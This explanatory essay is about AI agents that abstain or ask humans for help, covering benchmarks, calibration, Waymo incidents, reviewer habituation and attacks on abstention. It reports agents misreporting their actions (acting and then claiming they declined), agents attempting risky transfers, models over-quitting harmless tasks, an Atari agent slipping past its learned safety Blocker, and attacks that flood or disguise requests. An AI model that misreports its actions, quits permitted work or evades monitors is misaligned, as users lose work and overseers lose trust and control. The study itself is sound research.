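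Results on real robots are weaker and less certain. Across 120 attempts at six tasks, the progress probe told good moments from bad ones with an AUROC of 0.78. On one task, pouring coffee beans, its AUROC was 0.26, which is worse than guessing. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that spilled beans are hard to see, and that spills can happen by chance even when the robot moves normally. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports an AUROC of 1.00 on one set of simulated tasks but 0.84 on a real robot, with false alarms in 13 percent of successful attempts. There were so few real attempts that the true AUROC on the real robot could plausibly be anywhere from 0.64 to 1.00.

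To prevent a catastrophe, an alarm must also come early enough. On two sets of simulated tasks in the same paper, only 7 to 38 percent of alarms came before the failure had begun, depending on the detector. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by forecasting the outcome of a proposed action and estimating the risk before the robot carries it out.

Detecting task failure is also different from detecting when an imitator departs from what the human would do. An agent that emails the contract to an impostor does something the representative would not have done, but it completes the task on schedule, so a detector that looks for stalled progress would not flag it.

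### How reward training affects a language model's confidence

Language models are first trained to imitate human text, using a log(1/p) penalty that is lowest on average when their probabilities match the actual frequencies. Suppose the representative offers a call 70 percent of the time and a price list otherwise. A model that gives the call a probability of 0.70 has an average penalty of 0.61, while one that gives it 0.99 has an average penalty of 1.39.

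Developers then train the model by reward, which removes this incentive. Suppose offering a call matches what the representative sent 70 percent of the time, and a reply earns 1 if it matches and 0 if it doesn't. Always offering a call then earns 0.70 on average, while offering it 70 percent of the time earns only 0.58. Under a KL penalty with β at 0.04, the best policy offers the call 99.998 percent of the time. With β at 1, the figure is 78 percent, which fits the finding in *CARE-RFT* that a KL penalty preserved calibration.

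The distorted probabilities can still be useful. If the representative had offered the call only 60 percent of the time, the same training with β at 0.04 would produce 99.6 percent. Both figures are far too high, but they are in the right order. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Benjamin Plaut, Khanh Nguyen and Tu Trinh that found this pattern in chat models, whose probabilities were miscalibrated but still predicted which multiple-choice answers were right. A designer can use calibration data to set a sensible threshold on such scores, but taking 99.998 percent at face value will let the agent act far too often.

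Leading models also differ greatly in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, as a share of the questions it doesn't answer correctly. This share was 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra (Artificial Analysis, November 2026, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*). It was 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon (Artificial Analysis, October 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*).

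If a model can't answer 400 questions out of 1,000, a rate of 59 percent means it answers 236 of them wrongly instead of declining, and a rate of 4 percent means it does so for 16. The wide range among leading models suggests that guessing depends on how developers train them and is avoidable. But a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, so the rate doesn't measure how often a model declines questions it could have answered correctly.

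### An unclear task or an unknown choice?

An agent can have two different reasons to ask. If someone tells the sales agent to send the contract to Ana, and two clients are called Ana, the task is ambiguous and the representative would have to ask as well. If the instruction is to answer Ana's request for a discount, the task is clear, but the agent may not know what the representative would offer.

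Imitation can teach an agent to ask when the representative would ask, because the record may contain examples. But the representative never has to ask what the representative would do, so no email in the record shows that question, and imitation can't teach the agent to ask it. The agent needs some other signal, such as disagreement between models.

Most tests of language-model agents concern ambiguous tasks, while the proofs about imitators concern cases where the agent doesn't know what the human would choose. KnowNo, the system from *Robots That Ask For Help*, faced an ambiguous task when it had to choose between two bowls. Its task of sorting food by a simulated person's tastes was closer to the case in the proofs. Artificial Analysis tests neither, since its questions have known answers and don't involve anyone's preferences.

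To test the second case directly, researchers could hide some of the representative's past emails from the agent, have it give a probability for each possible reply, and compare those probabilities with what the representative sent. They would also need enough unfamiliar emails to see whether the agent's confidence falls when it should.

### Stopping in the middle of a task

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language-model agents stop when something is wrong with a task. The benchmark contains 263 pairs of tasks set in simulated software, such as email, banking and travel booking. The two tasks in a pair are almost identical, but a single change in one makes it wrong to proceed. For example, an instruction to send a patient's record might no longer identify the patient.

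To pass the second task, the agent must refuse or ask a question before taking the critical action. It scores on a pair only if it also completes the first task's critical steps, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that decides at random scores at most 25 percent.

The 17 models averaged 80.6 percent on tasks where they should act and 59.1 percent on tasks where they should abstain. Gemini 3.1 Pro got both halves of a pair right most often, 59.5 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4 percent, but it acted correctly less often than Gemini (76.5 percent against 90.5) and abstained correctly more often (79.0 percent against 65.4).

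The difficulty depended on what was wrong.

| Reason to abstain | Average share of pairs correct |
|---|---|
| The tools can't do the job, or a necessary one has failed | 61% |
| The stakes are high, or a risk emerges along the way | 46% |
| Information is missing, ambiguous or conflicting | 40% |
| The instructions contradict each other | 33% |

Only two of the benchmark's eight categories, missing details and ambiguous instructions, test whether an agent asks about an unclear task. The other six test whether it notices contradictions, dangers, conflicting evidence or inadequate tools. No category tests whether the agent knows what a particular person would choose.

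Under Chow's rule, an agent should abstain more readily when a mistake would do more harm. But the models abstained correctly less often on tasks that would change something, such as sending an email or deleting a file (58.5 percent), than on tasks that only called for a report (61.8 percent). Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account lacked the money.

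In tasks where the problem appeared only partway through, 74 percent of the agents' failures to stop happened after a tool had already shown them the problem. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. In 2.6 percent of the runs where an agent should have abstained, it took the action and then told the user that it had declined. In another 17.8 percent, the agent did no harm but did not explain that it had stopped.

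All 17 models predate the current generation, so today's scores may be higher. But newer models that were better at the tasks were not always better at abstaining. Newer Claude and Gemini models abstained correctly more often than their predecessors, by 13 and 22 percentage points respectively, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting but worse at abstaining. Each model attempted each task once, and the scores have a margin of error of about 5.5 points, so small differences between models mean little.

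### Telling an agent to quit

Instructions that mention quitting can make agents more willing to stop. Bonagiri and colleagues tested 12 models on 144 simulated tasks in which the requests were harmless but left out something important. Each model worked under three sets of instructions. The first didn't mention quitting, the second allowed it, and the third required the agent to quit if it couldn't rule out harm or needed more information to act safely.

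In one task, a user asks the agent to withdraw all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note lists two addresses. With the first set of instructions, the agent sent the money to the first address without comment. With the second, it recognised that the note was ambiguous but still sent the money. Only with the third did it stop and ask which address was right. As in AgentAbstain, noticing a problem and stopping because of it were separate abilities.

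A language model scored the results for safety and helpfulness, each from 0 to 3. Allowing agents to quit raised the average safety score by 0.17, and requiring them to quit raised it by 0.39. The average helpfulness score fell by only 0.03 under the strictest instructions. But under the scoring guide, a justified decision to quit earned a 2 for helpfulness, the same as good progress with a minor error, so the small drop doesn't mean that the agents did almost as much work.

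The average also combines models that responded very differently. Under the strictest instructions, the smallest Llama model quit less than 1 percent of its tasks, and its safety score fell slightly. The six proprietary models gained an average of 0.64 in safety and lost about 0.10 in helpfulness. Among them, GPT-4o quit 58 percent of its tasks and lost 0.31 in helpfulness. Claude 4 Sonnet's safety score rose the most, from 1.02 to 2.23, and its helpfulness score barely changed, but it quit 72 percent of its tasks, leaving the user to clarify them or do them without the agent.

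## What if declining to act does harm, or nobody is free to answer?

If the sales agent doesn't send an email, it rarely hurts anyone, because the client just waits an hour for the representative to reply. But a car in the middle of a junction or a surgical robot halfway through an operation can't simply wait, because standing still may do as much harm as a wrong move.

The argument for abstention depends on the premise that abstaining is safe, as does much of the theory. Goel and colleagues count only the harm an agent does before it stops. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* assumes a mentor who answers every question before the agent has to act, such as a doctor ready to take over from an AI surgeon.

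### When is it safe to stop?

Stopping is safe only if, whenever the agent might stop, it can take some action that avoids catastrophe until a human takes over. An email agent can wait, and a car may be able to pull over if there is somewhere to do so. A surgical robot that has just cut an artery may have no such action, so it needs to ask a human before the first cut.

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, call a catastrophe "locally avoidable" if a change of course just beforehand prevents it. They trained agents to play Atari games and declared certain outcomes catastrophic. In Pong, one such outcome was the paddle going near the bottom of the screen, which the agent can always avoid by moving up at the last moment. Losing a point is often not locally avoidable, because the decisive mistake came hundreds of frames earlier, so an agent that first becomes unsure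 just before the loss asks for help too late to prevent it.

The fallback also has to work in the conditions that made the agent unsure. Several self-driving vehicle companies told the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles are often designed to reach a "minimal risk condition", typically by pulling off the road, if they can't contact a human in time. The office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), points out that this assumes the vehicle can pull over without human guidance. A car that is unsure because snow has hidden the edge of the road may also be unable to find a safe place to stop.

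Waiting must also stay safe for as long as it lasts. On July 4, 2026, dozens of Waymo's driverless taxis stalled in gridlock after a fireworks display in San Francisco. Several ran out of battery, according to The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026).

Small risks from stopping add up. If an agent stops once in 1,000 steps, and one stop in 1,000 causes a disaster, stopping causes a disaster once in a million steps, however well the agent behaves otherwise. If it becomes more cautious and stops ten times as often, that risk may grow tenfold.

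Chow's rule still applies, but the loss from asking now includes the chance of disaster. If stopping on a motorway has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a fatal crash and driving on has a one in 10,000 chance, the agent should drive on, even though it would never accept the risk of driving on if it could wait safely. The human's good record contains little evidence about what happens when a car stops where a human would have kept going.

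### Why questions arrive together

Suppose a firm runs 1,000 agents, each of which takes one step a minute and asks for help once in 1,000 steps, so that one question arrives per minute on average. If each answer takes two minutes, two people are busy on average. With five people on duty and questions arriving at random, someone can start on about 94 percent of questions immediately, according to a standard queueing formula.

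If half the agents ask in the same minute, those five people need 200 minutes to clear the queue.

If the agents became unsure independently, the chance of this happening in any given minute would be about 10⁻¹²⁰¹. But copies of one agent share the same training data, knowledge gaps and threshold for asking, so a new pricing policy or a new kind of scam can make all of them unsure at once. Better detection of unfamiliar situations makes the surge larger, because fewer copies carry on without noticing the change.

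The average rate of asking is almost useless for predicting a surge, because a yearly surge of 500 questions adds only about 0.1 percent to the firm's annual total. The theorems about asking for help limit the total number of questions, but not how many arrive at once.

### The San Francisco power outage

On December 20, 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. They then wait until someone answers, as Waymo (2026) explained to the California Public Utilities Commission.

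The first traffic signals failed around noon, and the cars handled the outages for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level and answers slowed. Some cars waited for answers at dark intersections. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

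Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that Waymo classed as needing outside help. More than 96 percent of these ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo notes that some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion. Soon after the outage, Waymo said in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but acknowledged a "concentrated spike" in requests and a backlog that added to congestion.

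The city described the harm in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). A stopped Waymo held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to an active fire. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, because ending new trips did not clear the cars already stuck. The city concedes that the cars' effects are hard to separate from those of the outage.

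Emergency dispatchers also had trouble reaching a human. They called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. By July 2026, a state law would require companies like Waymo to connect first responders to a human within 30 seconds, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

The staffing figures help explain the backlog. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). If staffing was similar in December and all 829 cars had requested help at once, each assistant would have had about 12 cars to help, even with no requests from the rest of the fleet. The actual demand is unknown because all seven companies that Markey's office questioned refused to say how often their vehicles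 request help.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems right. Each car did what a cautious agent should do, but whether asking was safe depended on how many other cars were asking. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests in its early days out of caution and was now adapting them to the size of its fleet.

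### How reliable is the human who answers?

Even a prompt answer can be wrong. The US National Transportation Safety Board described a January 2026 case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A school bus in Austin, Texas, had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus.

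Nobody was hurt, and the investigators' findings are preliminary. The car was acting correctly when it requested advice, and the advice led it to break the law. Waymo says its cars can reject a remote assistant's advice, but this one didn't. An imitation agent would have even less reason to reject it, because it treats whatever the human chooses as correct. In November 2026 the US road-safety regulator opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

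People who answer many questions may also stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of Claude Code, a programming agent, approve 97 percent of its permission requests. Most of those commands are probably routine, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. A test with dangerous commands provides stronger evidence. Testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent, according to Hyrax's report of Anthropic's results. They blocked about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands, and its performance did not decline. Anthropic cited this comparison when it made automatic review the default on several plans.

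*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar pattern among people who review code written by AI agents. Over time they approved more of it and wrote 28 percent fewer comments. The reviewers may have learned that the agents deserved trust, but those whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. The paper takes this as a sign of habit, though it can't rule out that some of the reduced effort was rational.

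Some questions are also impossible to answer well. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents that work with people's files and found that weak human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had approved actions automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, for example showing a command to run a script but not what the script would do to the files.

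Careless approvals of an imitator's requests do lasting damage if the designers add them to its training data. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) interviewed and surveyed software practitioners and found that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue. It warned against using past decisions to set future permissions. An imitator that asks whether to send a stranger a contract and gets an absent-minded "yes" will treat the answer as evidence that the representative sends contracts to strangers, and will be less likely to ask next time.

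*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them. Reviewers who miss too many can take a break, move to another task or retrain. The paper also recommends choosing reviewers who don't benefit from approving the work. Planted errors can reveal a careless reviewer, but they are weak evidence that a reviewer is careful, because someone who catches all of 20 planted errors could still be missing 14 percent of such errors in the long run.

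### How much human labour does oversight take?

*Trial without Error* gives an early measure of the labour involved. A human watched an agent play a slowed-down game and blocked every catastrophic action. After about four hours, a neural network called the Blocker, trained to imitate the human's decisions, took over. Saunders and colleagues estimated the human's time as

time per frame × frames per catastrophic attempt × number of catastrophic attempts needed for training.

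| Game | Time per frame | Frames per attempt | Attempts needed | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, with an untrained agent | 0.8 seconds | 166 | 120 | About 4 hours |
| Pong, with an agent that already avoids most catastrophes | 0.8 seconds | 100,000 | 120 | About 110 days |

The safer the agent, the longer a human has to watch it to collect enough examples of danger. Saunders and colleagues estimated that a human would have to watch for at least a year for a harder game, Montezuma's Revenge.

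Abstention could greatly reduce this time, because the agent would choose which cases the human sees. If it asked about only one frame in 1,000, the 110 days would shrink to less than three hours. But as Saunders and colleagues point out, this is safe only if the agent always asks about new kinds of catastrophe.

Human mistakes mattered in these experiments too. In the game Road Runner, the first Blocker let the agent die about twice in every 1,000 frames. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the Blocker's 20,000 training frames. After retraining, the death rate fell by a factor of 20. In Pong and Space Invaders, where the catastrophes were simpler, the Blocker prevented all of them.

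Automatic reviewers such as Anthropic's classifier now do much of this work without tiring. But a reviewer that misses 11 percent of dangerous commands reduces the number that get through only about ninefold. A reviewer that learned from human decisions may also fail in unfamiliar situations for the same reasons as the agent it supervises.

### Attacks on abstention

An attacker can stop an agent that abstains when unsure by sending it inputs it finds unfamiliar. A competitor could send the sales agent strange emails until its questions leave the representative no time for real clients. The attacker doesn't need to trick the agent into doing anything harmful, and the attack works better on an agent that is good at noticing unfamiliar situations. It can also help a second attack succeed, because a representative who has just answered 50 pointless questions is more likely to approve a dangerous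 request.

The opposite attack makes an unfamiliar request look familiar, so that the agent never asks. The impostor whose address differs from the client's by one letter relies on this. The same failure can happen without an attacker. In Road Runner, the agent could earn more points by dying at the right moment and replaying the first level. The early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another way: waiting for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen. That position looked unlike the Blocker's training examples, and the Blocker did not stop the agent.

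Persistence also helps an attacker. If the agent fails to ask about one disguised request in 100, and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 300 times has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

A designer can limit how many questions any one sender may trigger, and put questions about unknown senders in a separate queue so that a flood of them doesn't delay the others. But an attacker with many addresses can get around the limit, and a genuine new client may wait a long time in that queue. Designers can counter disguised requests by limiting repeated attempts and sending a random sample of apparently familiar cases to a human. But if the sample is 1 percent, a single disguised request has a 99 percent chance of escaping it.

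A check that doesn't depend on the agent's doubts is a stronger defence for a few dangerous actions. For example, the firm could phone the client at a number already on file before sending any contract. This takes time and protects only the actions that somebody thought to list. Lowering the agent's threshold for asking doesn't fully defend against both attacks, because an agent that asks more readily is harder to deceive but easier to paralyse.

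### Buying time

An agent usually has more options than carrying on or freezing. A car can slow down, look for a place to park, and stop in its lane only if nothing else is possible. During the outage, Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and return to their depots in waves. An email agent can tell the client that an answer will come tomorrow. Saunders and colleagues suggest that in some environments the agent could block a suspicious action and let a human judge it later, so nobody has to be ready at every moment.

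These fallbacks affect staffing because they lengthen the time an agent can safely wait. The table shows how many people 1,000 agents would need if each question takes two minutes to answer and must be answered before waiting becomes dangerous.

| Agents that ask at once | Safe to wait 2 minutes | Safe to wait 10 minutes | Safe to wait an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 people | 10 people | 2 people |
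| 500 | 500 people | 100 people | 17 people |

The agent can also ask earlier, while it still has options, because a late handoff can be worse than none, as Goel and colleagues found in one version of Space Invaders. The connection delay is small. Waymo's median is 0.15 to 0.25 seconds each way, during which a car at 35 miles per hour travels two to four metres. The wait for a free human can be far longer, and it is longest during a surge, so an agent that plans for the usual wait will ask too late when help is scarce. Asking earlier also means asking on weaker evidence, so the agent will ask more often.

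Many questions in a surge have the same answer, so one person can answer them together. Waymo now has an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals, and can mark a whole region as having a blackout so that cars there ask less often. But a mistake in a shared answer would reach every car. If the wrong answer about the school bus had applied to the whole fleet, far more cars might have driven past buses. People may at least give more thought to one large question than to many small ones. According to Hyrax, Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the agent's plans but only 3 percent of its individual requests, though plans may contain more to object to.

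If none of this reduces the surge enough, the firm can limit the number of copies. Five people who take two minutes per answer can answer 25 questions in ten minutes. If a single event could make half the copies ask at once, and waiting is safe for only ten minutes, the firm should run no more than 50 copies that the event could affect. To run 1,000 such copies, it would need 100 people on call, only two of whom would normally be busy at any moment. That is expensive, and people who are rarely needed may get out of practice.

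Spreading the copies across several cities helps with a blackout, but not with a scam or a faulty software update that reaches every copy. San Francisco's transport agency asked the state to make companies write emergency plans and test them with public agencies, with stricter requirements for larger fleets. After the July 4 gridlock, the city's mayor also asked the state for new standards, KQED reported.
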